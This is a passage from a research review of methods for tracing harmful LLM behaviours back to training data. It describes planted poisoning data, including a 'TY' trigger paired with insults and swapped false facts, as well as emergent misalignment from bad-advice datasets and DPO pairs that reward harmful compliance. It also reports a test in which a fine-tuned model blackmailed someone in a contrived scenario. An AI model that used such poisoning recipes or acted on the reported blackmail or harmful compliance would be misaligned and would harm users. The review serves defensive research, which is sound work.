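Li and colleagues tested RepT on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with three kinds of planted data. In the first, they mixed 250 answers to harmful requests with 4,750 ordinary instructions. In the second, they took 5,000 ordinary instructions and altered 5% of them, putting "TY" before the prompt and an insult in the response. In the third, they mixed 100 false statements with 900 ordinary examples. One version replaced silver's symbol, Ag, with sodium's, Na, and another replaced Canada with Korea.

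After training on the planted data, the models showed the harmful and insulting behaviours in more than 99% of tests and the false facts in 78–87%. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Qwen2.5-7B. A random ranking would score about 0.05 on the first two tasks and 0.1 on the others. LoGra compresses gradients to reduce the computing resources that influence functions need.

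| Method | Harmful answers | "TY" trigger | Ag to Na | Canada to Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.116 | 0.054 | 0.656 | 0.636 |
| TracIn | 0.261 | 0.066 | 0.702 | 0.736 |
| LESS | 0.728 | 0.113 | 0.330 | 0.415 |
| LoGra | 0.205 | 0.047 | 0.723 | 0.748 |
| RepT | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.939 |

Two other baselines, DataInf and RapidIn, did no better than the best of these gradient methods. On the other two models, RepT again scored between 0.93 and 1 on every task, far above the other methods.

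RepT's speed advantage over LESS depends on how the model was trained. On Llama-2-7B with LoRA, RepT took 0.37 hours and LESS took 0.56. When training updated all the weights, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140, because LESS then processes gradients for billions of weights.

The weight-gradient methods scored low partly because dot products favour short responses. When Li and colleagues normalised the gradients, TracIn's score for harmful answers on Qwen rose from 0.261 to 0.561. They also traced one test answer at a time, whereas Kowal and colleagues averaged over several in their main experiment, although one answer worked about as well for Kowal and colleagues.

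RepT's own scores are impressive, but the tasks are easy. In the first, a method only has to tell harmful requests from ordinary instructions. *DATE-LM*'s activation method was almost perfect at this too until the ordinary data included refusals of harmful requests, and Li and colleagues did not try that version. In the second task, a search for prompts starting with "TY" would find every planted example. In the third, the planted answers all contain the same wrong word, as in *DATE-LM*'s test of false facts.

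They also never retrained the model without the examples RepT ranked highest, so the results don't show whether RepT can identify which planted examples caused the harmful behaviour. They acknowledge that RepT may work less well for subtle behaviours that arise from many examples together.

### Comparing with a reader of the data

Neither Kowal and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested an LLM judge as an attribution method. Both studies used a judge or classifier only to score the models' outputs. The experiments therefore don't show whether an LLM judge could have found the harmful data just by reading the training set.

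In most of these datasets, a model prompted to read the examples may well have been able to find the harmful ones. Dangerous medical advice is easy to recognise, and a model that can solve GSM8K problems can probably spot a wrong solution if the rubric asks about errors as well as harm. So although the flawed maths data gives the strongest evidence for gradients over activations, it doesn't show that gradients work better than prompting a capable model.

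*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) filled part of this gap. (Paulo and Jaburi had also worked on Concept Influence.) Each training dataset contained 5,900 examples of bad advice on careers, cars or education. The aim was to find which of these examples mattered most, a harder task for a reader because all of them were harmful.

To trace misalignment in OLMo 3 7B, one study sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and used an LLM judge to score them. It then combined the gradients of these answers, with aligned and misaligned answers counting in opposite directions. This should cancel out features that all the answers share, such as being written in English or giving advice. The study compared EK-FAC with WildGuard's estimate of how harmful each training example was, and trained 12 models for each set of removed examples.

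The table gives the approximate share of misaligned answers after they removed 20% of the career advice.

| Examples removed | Ranked by EK-FAC | Ranked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| Highest-ranked 20% | 40% | No significant change |
| Lowest-ranked 20% | Almost 55% | 47% |

Removing a random 20% barely changed the rate. EK-FAC therefore identified differences between harmful examples that WildGuard mostly missed. A simpler method, cosine similarity between gradients, did nearly as well. In a control with risky financial advice, however, EK-FAC did worst of the attribution methods (see "Behaviours that remain after the blamed data are removed").

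Paulo and colleagues also divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained on each group separately. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the most influential tenth raised misalignment by about 20 percentage points and the least influential lowered it by about 20. In the groups between them, misalignment mostly rose with influence. WildGuard's ranking showed a similar but usually weaker trend.

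Some of this difference may come from how well the models learned to give bad advice. After training on the least influential 20% of the data, models gave bad advice within the subject of the training data just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% normally. An example that teaches the narrow task poorly would also do less to cause broad misalignment.

When half of the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a random bad example above a random good one, was 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. The results after retraining are less clear, because Paulo and colleagues say both that WildGuard changed misalignment as much as EK-FAC did and that it filtered the data less well.

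An LLM judge also rated each training example, using a rubric that covered how wrong the advice was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user seemed, how subtle the error was and how confident the response sounded. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate. Choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by EK-FAC did. The rubric did not directly cover how likely an example was to cause broad misalignment, so a rubric that did might work better.

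Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differ from model to model, which a judge that reads only the text could not show. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice on cars, and some were negative for the other two subjects. When they filtered OLMo's data using another model's scores, the effect was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores.

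Activation-based scores do depend on the model, but Paulo and colleagues did not test one alongside their readers. Kowal and colleagues tested activation-based scores but did not compare them with a reader. It is therefore still unknown whether a persona vector can tell more damaging examples from less damaging ones when all of them are harmful. At the speed Kowal and colleagues measured, projection difference would rank one of these advice datasets in about 14 minutes, though checking the ranking would still require retraining.

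## A harmful behaviour from real preference training

Planted examples may be easier to find than the causes of a real problem. Xiao and Aranguri compared an LLM judge, an activation-based method and LESS on a behaviour that nobody planted. OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction.

The effect can be strong on a single prompt. When Xiao and Aranguri asked the model for a message spreading false information about a competitor, it refused every time. When they added "(no more than 50 words)", it complied in 95% of its responses. But the average over their 120 test prompts was 7.63%. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 averaged 25%.

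The preference data came from an automated process. Several language models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the preferred response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response. If GPT-4o gave a harmful answer a higher grade than a refusal, training on the resulting pair taught OLMo to comply.

### How each method ranked the pairs

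The gradient and activation methods both needed examples of the behaviour, which Xiao and Aranguri collected as follows:

1. Have Grok, a language model from xAI, write 8,000 harmful requests, and add one to three formatting instructions to each.
2. Sample 100 responses to each request, with and without the added instructions, from the model before DPO and the model after it.
3. Have GPT-5-mini score the responses for toxicity from 0 to 100.
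4. Keep the requests that produced toxic responses only after DPO and only with the added instructions. This left 150.
5. Pair a harmful response to each of these requests with a harmless one from the model before DPO.

The activation-based method used the average difference across these 150 pairs, measured at layer 20, as its direction. Adding twice this average to the SFT model's activations raised its compliance with harmful requests that included formatting instructions from about 0% to 29%, but barely changed its compliance with the same requests without those instructions. The direction therefore represents this behaviour fairly well, and Xiao and Aranguri ranked the training pairs by their alignment with it.

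LESS was designed for examples with a single response, so they replaced its usual loss with the DPO loss. Let p be a prompt, r⁺ the preferred response and r⁻ the rejected one. Let m be how much more training has raised the log-probability of r⁺ than that of r⁻, compared with the model before DPO. The loss on the pair is −log σ(βm), where β is a constant and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Its gradient is

−β σ(−βm) × [∇log P(r⁺ | p) − ∇log P(r⁻ | p)].

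The part in brackets is the difference between the gradients of the two responses, so LESS, like the activation method, scores the contrast within a pair. The multiplier in front shrinks as the model learns the preference, but it changes only the gradient's length. LESS compares directions, so the multiplier should have little effect on its scores.

They kept the original settings of LESS, including its briefly trained LoRA. The targets were the 150 pairs, with the harmful response marked as preferred. A training pair therefore scores high if learning its preference would change the LoRA much as learning to prefer the harmful responses would.

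GPT-5-mini, the LLM judge, ranked the pairs by difference in toxicity. It also decided which of the retrained models' responses were harmful, using a very similar instruction, so the ranking started with almost the same definition of harm as the test.

They also tried variants of two of the methods. The activation variant compared each training pair with all 150 differences separately and kept the highest similarity. A second judge gave high scores only to responses that were both harmful and followed specific instructions in the prompt.

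### Results after retraining

Xiao and Aranguri removed the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs in each ranking and repeated the whole DPO run from the SFT checkpoint. In other runs, they kept those pairs but switched their labels, so the rejected response became the preferred one. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on the 120 test prompts. Retraining on the unchanged data gave 7.63%.

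| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activations, average direction | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Activations, closest of 150 | 4.98 | 5.86 | 4.52 | 6.52 | 6.34 | 1.77 |
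| Judge, toxicity | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Judge, toxicity and instructions | 3.17 | 3.52 | 4.25 | 7.42 | 6.27 | 2.53 |

All the methods found pairs that mattered. Every removal based on a ranking gave a lower rate than any of the random removals.

The main claim is that the activation method outperforms the other two, reducing harmful responses by 63% with removal and 78% with switching. Both figures come from the largest intervention. Xiao and Aranguri acknowledge that LESS and the toxicity judge did better than the activation method when only 3,000 pairs were removed. At 12,000 pairs, LESS did slightly better with removal and much better with switching. Averaged over the three sizes of removal, the harmful response rate was 3.7% for the toxicity judge, 3.8% for the activation method and 4.2% for LESS.

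The best method therefore depends on how much data a developer is willing to lose. Removing the toxicity judge's top 3,000 pairs, or 0.8% of the data, lowered the rate to 3.48%. The activation method lowered it to 2.86%, but required removing ten times as many pairs.

The result also depends on the version of the activation method. The variant that used the closest of the 150 differences did worse than both judges at every removal size.

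The second judge helps check whether leaving formatting out of the first judge's instruction hurt its performance. Xiao and Aranguri conclude that asking about instruction-following generally made the ranking worse. In their results, however, filtering with the second judge led to a lower harmful rate than filtering with the first in three of the six comparisons and a higher rate in the other three. Removing 3,000 pairs with the second judge gave a harmful rate of 3.17%, the lowest of any method for that number of pairs.

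### How much could be chance

The random removals suggest that training runs vary a good deal. Removing 12,000 random pairs raised the harmful rate to 8.18%, while removing 3,000 or 30,000 lowered it below 7%. There is no obvious reason for the effect to change direction twice as more pairs are removed, so most of this variation is probably due to chance.

If random removal has no effect, these three runs and the run on unchanged data are four repetitions of the same experiment. Their standard deviation is about 0.7 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 1 point. Differences of less than about 2 points could easily be due to chance. Four runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the true threshold could be higher.

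By this standard, the activation method's advantage over LESS after removing 30,000 pairs (2.9 points) is probably real, and so is LESS's advantage after switching 12,000 (3.8 points). The activation method's lead over the toxicity judge after removing 30,000 pairs (0.75 points) and the judge's lead after removing 3,000 (1.65 points) are both too small to rely on.

The published 95% intervals are much narrower, extending between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points on either side of each rate. Xiao and Aranguri say they computed them by resampling the test prompts, so the intervals cover uncertainty about which prompts were in the test but not variation between training runs. They may be too narrow even as a measure of uncertainty about the prompts. The published interval for the 8.18% rate is 0.49 points on either side, which is what 12,000 independent responses would give. But there were only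 120 prompts, and responses to the same prompt are not independent if some prompts trigger the behaviour far more often than others.

Random switching is a harder baseline to beat than random removal, because it lowered the harmful rate to about 5% at both larger sizes. Switching the activation method's top 30,000 pairs lowered the rate by 6 points, compared with 2.7 points for 30,000 random pairs. At 12,000 pairs, switching the method's top pairs left a higher rate than switching random ones. Random switching may weaken the effects of DPO in general, because the switched pairs contradict much of what the model learns from the other pairs.

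It is also odd that switching 3,000 pairs worked worse than removing them for every method. A switched pair no longer trains the model to comply and should train it to refuse, so switching should work at least as well. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that it takes a minimum number of correct labels to overcome the noise. This could explain why a few switches have little effect, but not why removing the same pairs has a much larger one.

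### Why LESS got worse with more removals

The harmful rate was 5.78% after removing LESS's top 30,000 pairs, compared with 3.10% after removing its top 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for training pairs less similar to the target, while similarity between activations reflects meaning and stays reliable further down the ranking.

A noisy ranking would explain why removing more pairs stopped helping, but not why the rate rose. The top 30,000 pairs include the top 12,000, so if the other 18,000 were irrelevant, removing them as well should have left the rate near 3%. For the rate to rise, those 18,000 pairs would have to discourage the behaviour on balance.

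The switching results count against that explanation. If the additional pairs discouraged harmful answers, switching their labels should have made the model more harmful, but the rate stayed almost the same, at 2.57% with 12,000 switches and 2.51% with 30,000. An unusually bad training run could also explain the 5.78%. Repeating that run a few times would help show whether LESS really gets worse at larger sizes.

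### What the highest-ranked pairs contain

The pairs that the activation method ranked highest often contained openly objectionable requests with detailed instructions about tone or format. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The preferred response was the poem, and the rejected one was a refusal. Xiao and Aranguri describe such pairs as mislabelled because they reward the model for complying when it should refuse.

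Someone reading the data for harmful content could have noticed these pairs, which helps explain why a simple toxicity score worked so well. As in the planted-data tests, the harmful training data resembled the behaviour, so gradient methods had little advantage over a reader.

The lowest-ranked pairs showed the opposite pattern, with refusals preferred over compliance. The dataset therefore contained preferences for both behaviours, and the ranking alone does not explain why the model learned to comply when prompts included formatting instructions.

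### Costs and side effects

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the activation method (12 hours on an H100 graphics processor), $320 with LESS (128 H100 hours) and $500 with the toxicity judge (OpenAI's charge for GPT-5-mini).

These figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 examples that LESS and the activation method used as targets. As described, that search required GPT-5-mini to score 3.2 million responses, while the judge's ranking required scores for only about 757,000. If each score cost the same, the search would have cost about $2,100 in judging alone. The toxicity judge needed no such examples, so it may have been the cheapest method for this investigation. The activation method would be much cheaper for someone who already had examples of the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri limit their claim about its cost to the stage after the examples have been found.

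Removing pairs did little harm to the model's other abilities. On GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, the retrained models scored between 70.3% and 74.7%, compared with 72.5% for the baseline. Results on IFEval, a test of following instructions, also changed little. Switching 30,000 labels lowered the GSM8K score to between 68.2% and 69.4%. Switching the labels of random pairs lowered it about as much, so the drop probably comes from the number of labels switched rather than the choice of pairs.

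The models may also have become slightly more likely to refuse safe requests that look unsafe. The baseline refused 6.8% of these requests on XSTest, compared with 8.4–10.8% after removals by the three main methods and 7.2–8.8% after random removals. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the differences between methods are too small to interpret.

### Removing whole source models

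Twenty language models had written the responses, so Xiao and Aranguri also checked whether some contributed more than others to the behaviour. For each ranking, they calculated what share of each source model's preferred responses appeared in the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares and retrained OLMo.

The methods chose different sets of four models. The table shows how many pairs had a preferred response from one of the chosen models. The number of pairs removed was larger, because it also included pairs in which only the rejected response came from one of these models.

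| Ranking | Pairs with a preferred response from the four models | Share of all pairs | Harmful responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, average direction | 99,004 | 26% | 2.33% |
| Activations, closest of 150 | 92,622 | 24% | 1.17% |
| LESS | 49,159 | 13% | 3.28% |
| Judge, toxicity | 32,099 | 8% | 3.03% |

The lowest harmful rate in the study was 1.17%, and GSM8K performance did not drop. But the activation methods removed far more data than the judge did, so these results don't compare the rankings fairly. A better baseline would remove source models at random until the amounts of removed data matched.

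The source models' contributions were also less uneven than the results suggest. InternLM-2.5-20B had the highest share in the activation ranking, but only 1.87% of its preferred responses were in the top 3,000 pairs, compared with an average of 0.79% for all 20 models. Removing every pair that involves such a model also discards a lot of data that was probably unrelated to the behaviour.

### Predicting changes before training

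All these rankings start from a known behaviour. To look for unknown ones, Xiao and Aranguri compared activation differences for random user prompts with those for random training pairs, and grouped the prompts and pairs that matched. The groups showed that DPO had made OLMo 2 use more bold text, give longer replies to greetings and comply more with harmful requests. In OLMo 3 7B, the same method pointed to harmful role-play. On the prompts in that group, harmful responses rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after. But Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that this method alone would have found the effect of formatting instructions, which they first noticed because many user prompts had the same unusual form.

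Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to predict such changes before DPO. They take features from a sparse autoencoder, then group related features and similar training pairs. For each group of pairs, they calculate how much more often a feature appears in preferred responses than in rejected ones, then subtract the same difference for the rest of the data. If a refusal feature appears in 20% of a group's preferred responses and 30% of its rejected ones, the difference is −10 points. If the difference elsewhere is +2 points, the score is −12, which predicts that DPO will reduce refusals on such material.

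They tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would mean they accounted for all the variation. For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the results don't show how well the predictions would hold for other kinds of prompt. The researchers also found pairs that rewarded compliance with harmful requests. Ai2 (2026), the institute that built OLMo, describes how they traced part of OLMo's increased compliance to individual pairs of this kind.

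Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's summary of this work, claims an important advantage over having a language model read the dataset, because a reader has to guess what the model will learn while Goodfire can measure it, but it gives no experiment to support this. Bhalla and colleagues compare ways of changing the data or the training, and ways of detecting a concept inside the model, but they do not compare gradient attribution, an LLM judge and activation-based attribution with one another. Before training, they measure the difference between preferred and rejected responses, which a language model could estimate by reading them. A direct test of Goodfire's claim would be to give a judge the same groups of pairs, ask it which behaviours would increase, and compare its R² with 0.9.

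## Behaviours that remain after the blamed data are removed

Every method that ranks training examples relies on the assumption that a limited set of examples caused the behaviour. Rosser and Lee (2026) tested this assumption in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* and could not find such a set for most of the behaviours they studied. Whichever method they used to choose examples, removing them usually had no more effect than removing the same number at random.

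Their evidence comes from a forum post that was not peer reviewed. The post describes a short project in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The project used a much reduced version of the model's original training.

### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee started from OLMo 3 7B as it stood after mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They then trained a LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's SFT data. They picked seven behaviours that differed between the models before and after this training:

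- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers that favour the Chinese government's position
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee wrote 100 questions and a rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and three other methods. In the first, an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and scored how far its response might encourage the behaviour, even indirectly. The second used a probe, a simple classifier, to score examples by their activations. They had trained the probe to separate responses that strongly showed the behaviour from responses that showed the opposite. The third measured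 how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on each example, and compared this with the average shift on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

Retraining the LoRA without the top 10% of each ranking, or the top 25% in a second round, rarely reduced any behaviour except refusal more than removing random examples did. This is especially surprising for "your feelings are valid", because only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 examples did not make the model say it any less, whichever method chose them.

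The probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks. But the model from that run also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours, so the fine-tuning as a whole had probably failed. For the habit of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also removed data in successive steps, using the judge's ranking. The behaviour declined as the data shrank, but it declined just as fast when they removed data at random.

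Unlike the other behaviours, refusal clearly fell after removal of the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest. Xiao and Aranguri similarly found that removing preference pairs lowered OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests, which also depends on when a model refuses.

### Training without the relevant data

The failures could mean that all four methods missed the responsible examples. Two further experiments make this less likely, because neither depends on a ranking.

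In one experiment, Rosser and Lee trained the mid-trained model only on coding problems, or only on problems in reasoning and science. Coding data contain little about politics, ethics or distress, yet the models became more liberal and more inclined to present both sides. Use of bold type and validation of feelings increased less than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase. When Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of the refusal examples found by the judge and the probe to the coding data, refusal returned. Together with the removal result, this is good evidence that those examples taught the model to refuse.

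The other experiment concerned bold type, which a program can find without any attribution method. Rosser and Lee deleted every double asterisk, the markup for bold, from the training data. The share of the model's answers that used bold did not fall.

This result is striking, but the measure records only whether an answer contains any bold, so it would miss a reduction from ten bold phrases to two. The headings and lists around the deleted markup may also have kept encouraging structured answers.

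### A control with planted financial advice

Rosser and Lee tested whether their methods could find a cause when there was one. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which is known to cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model. GPT-4o then judged 100 sampled answers from the retrained model to each of eight questions.

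| Method used to choose 6,000 examples | Harmful examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Share of all harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0 | 0 | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 1,942 | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 76.4% | 2.65% |
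| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 100.0% | 0.00% |

The judge did best by a wide margin. The task suited it, since a language model can easily tell risky financial advice from ordinary conversation. Its prompt differed from the one in the main experiment only in the description of the behaviour, so its failures in the main experiment were not due to a generally useless prompt. However, the prompt told it to look for signs such as deference and excessive hedging, which have little to do with bold type.

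EK-FAC barely improved on random removal. The difference was 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points if we count only the uncertainty from sampling about 800 answers per model, so it could easily be chance.

Comparing EK-FAC with the activation method is more informative. EK-FAC removed 191 more harmful examples, but after retraining, its model gave misaligned answers about twice as often. A benchmark that only counted recovered labels would rank EK-FAC higher despite this result.

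This can happen because some harmful examples do more damage than others. Paulo and colleagues found that training on some tenths of a bad-advice dataset caused far more misalignment than training on others. EK-FAC may have removed many of the less damaging examples and left the more damaging ones. It may also have removed ordinary conversations that would have counteracted the advice. The 6-point difference may also be due to chance. It is about four times its sampling error, but that error doesn't include variation between training runs, which the post does not report.

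Here EK-FAC did slightly better on label recovery but much worse at finding the examples with the largest effect. This counts against the defence that gradient methods score poorly on labels because they pick out examples by their effect. It also fits the poor results that Li and colleagues reported for influence functions. But Kowal and colleagues got better results from gradients in Concept Influence, which replaces the target answers with a direction for the harmful trait, so the choice of target may be part of the problem.

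### Why the failures do not rank the methods

Some of EK-FAC, the judge, the probe and the activation method may be better than others, even though the seven behaviours don't show it. Suppose that 15,000 of the 25,000 examples train the model to present both sides, and that any 5,000 of them are enough to produce the behaviour in full. A perfect method would rank those 15,000 above the rest. Deleting the top 25%, or 6,250 examples, would still leave 8,750 of them, so the behaviour would not change. Random deletion would give the same result.

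When even a perfect ranking would fail, the test can't distinguish good methods from bad ones. It does show developers that deleting a moderate amount of this data is unlikely to remove the behaviour. Of the seven behaviours, only refusal allows a comparison of the methods. The judge and the probe did best on it, and the probe cost much less. However, refusals are easy to recognise in the training data, so this is another case suited to reading the data.

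### Spread thinly or already present

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. The fine-tuning data may teach each behaviour through small effects spread over most of the examples. Alternatively, the model may already have been able to produce these behaviours after mid-training, as part of how it imitates an AI assistant, and fine-tuning only made it act as an assistant more often. On the second explanation, a coding problem with no political content can make the model more liberal, because answering it teaches the model to write as an assistant, and the assistant it has learned to imitate is liberal.

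The evidence for this elicitation explanation is fairly good. OLMo 3's mid-training data already included Tülu 3, a set of instructions and responses that Ai2 later adapted for the SFT data. Rosser and Lee found that the mid-trained model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after their fine-tuning. Some of the apparent change in behaviour may therefore come from the model staying on task more often.

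They tested this by starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", and separately by counting only usable answers. These adjustments brought the mid-trained model's results closer to the fine-tuned model's on the seven behaviours, and closed the gap for some of them. Considerable gaps remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that had been weaker after training on code alone.

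Another test used answers in which the published OLMo 3 model showed a behaviour. Each answer was cut off just before the behaviour appeared, and both the mid-trained and the published model continued it. For most behaviours, the mid-trained model continued in the same way. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusing, which suggests that fine-tuning taught these two behaviours.

Earlier work also showed that narrow training can bring out general abilities. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that models learned to follow a wide range of instructions after training on a single task, such as writing poems or recipes from their titles.

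Elicitation doesn't explain everything. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to validate feelings. Removing data did not stop this behaviour, which is what one would expect if the effect were spread over many examples. To reduce the role of mid-training, Rosser and Lee started from the model before that stage and trained four times as long, and it still developed mostly the same behaviours. They repeated the removal test for presenting both sides and validating feelings, and removal worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings at 10%. This is consistent with elicitation, because a model with a less developed assistant role should depend more on the fine-tuning data. The remaining behaviour could come from fine-tuning or from pretraining, since ordinary pretraining text may also contain conversations with assistants.

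The coding experiment does not cleanly separate the two explanations either, because language models wrote the responses in OLMo 3's SFT data and may have left traces of their own behaviour even in answers about code. A better test would use the same coding problems with responses from a model that lacks the behaviours. If the behaviours still appeared after training, that would be strong evidence for elicitation.

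### Swapping responses and dropping prompts

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update from June 2026, comes close to that test. It studied three unwanted traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT. The model doubted that the year was 2026, blackmailed someone in a contrived test scenario, and expressed negative emotion when a user repeatedly told it it was wrong.

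The researchers took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on them with four different sets of responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one set, and the fourth was the original responses, which two other models had written. The blackmail and the doubts about the date appeared with Gemini's responses but largely disappeared with all three other sets. Since the prompts and the starting model were the same, the responses must account for most of the difference. Negative emotion depended more on which prompts the researchers used.

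The researchers then identified 734 of the 10,000 prompts for which Gemini's response, the original response or both mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for only these prompts produced the doubts about the date, and using the original responses for only these prompts prevented them. When the researchers instead dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the rest, the doubts remained. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

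This is direct evidence that a set of examples can control a behaviour even when deleting those examples changes almost nothing. If the prompts about dates are removed, the model generalises from the remaining Gemini responses, which evidently also lead it to doubt the date. If other responses replace them, the model has examples of what to do instead. Google DeepMind therefore argues that attribution by removal suits behaviours that depend on a few examples, but not behaviours that any sufficiently large part of the data can cause.

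The finding also limits how much elicitation can explain, because changing the responses should make little difference if fine-tuning only brings out a fixed assistant from earlier training. Perhaps the responses influence which of several possible assistants the model imitates. The researchers consider this possibility, but their results, which they describe as preliminary, do not show whether the model learns a whole character or only generalises from milder examples of the trait.

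### Rewriting influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using influence functions. They wanted to know whether EK-FAC picks the wrong examples, or whether it picks the right ones and deleting them is a poor way to use them.

The difference is easiest to see with the influence score, s, which is positive when training on an example should make the target answers more probable. Leaving out the constant factor, three changes to the data have these predicted effects:

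- Deleting the example changes the target's log-probability by −s(original).
- Counting it twice changes it by +s(original).
- Replacing its response changes it by s(rewritten) − s(original).

Suppose an example scores −1 with its original response and +4 with a new one. Deleting it gains 1, while rewriting it gains 5, because the new response also pushes the model in the desired direction. Luo and colleagues found this kind of shift when they recomputed the scores of their selected examples after rewriting, with negative scores turning positive and rising the most. These scores are local estimates, and they caution that a rewriting experiment does not test whether the original scores were accurate.

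They mainly studied abstention, where the model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each of four models, they ranked 64,000 SFT examples by influence on 300 abstaining answers. They labelled the 1,600 highest-scoring examples helpful and the 1,600 lowest-scoring ones harmful. In one helpful example, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response is a refusal. In one harmful example, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response is a confident comparison.

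Luo and colleagues deleted each group, doubled its weight, or replaced its responses, then retrained the model with the remaining data in the same order. Deletion and doubling had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Changing the groups' weights further did not help, and neither did using 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600.

Rewriting the chosen responses worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after these responses were replaced with short statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer".

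| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting influential examples worked better than rewriting random ones in all eight cases, although the margin was under 2 points for Gemma's harmful group. The models also abstained on more questions that do have answers. For OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68% after rewriting the harmful group. Overall accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the original in every case.

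EK-FAC can find useful examples even when deleting them has little effect. On OLMo 2 1B, it led to larger and more lasting changes than gradient dot products, cosine similarity, TRAK or a probe for unanswerable questions. The probe did badly at increasing abstention, probably because many of its top examples already had abstaining responses, so rewriting them changed little.

Ranking examples by the size of their influence, regardless of sign, worked about as well as the signed ranking. This suggests that EK-FAC was good at finding prompts related to abstention but unreliable at predicting the direction of each example's effect. A language model might also find such prompts if asked to look for responses that answer unanswerable questions. Luo and colleagues did not compare EK-FAC with an LLM judge, so the experiment does not show that this task needs gradients.

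The results for refusing harmful requests, tested only on OLMo 2 7B, are less favourable to influence-based selection. On harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, the safety score fell from 0.79 with the original data to 0.33 when Luo and colleagues replaced the responses of helpful examples with statements of willingness to comply, but it also fell to 0.35 when they did this to random examples. Selection made more difference on another benchmark, HarmBench, where the score was 0.42 after changing the helpful examples and 0.63 after changing random ones. Replacing the helpful examples' responses with refusals raised the WildJailbreak score to 0.88 but lowered the XSTest score from 0.52 to 0.25, which Luo and colleagues attribute to refusals of harmless requests.

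Deleting either group barely changed the WildJailbreak score. This is compatible with Rosser and Lee's result. They reduced refusal by deleting data, but they removed at least 10% of it instead of 2.5%, and their best rankings came from a judge and a probe.

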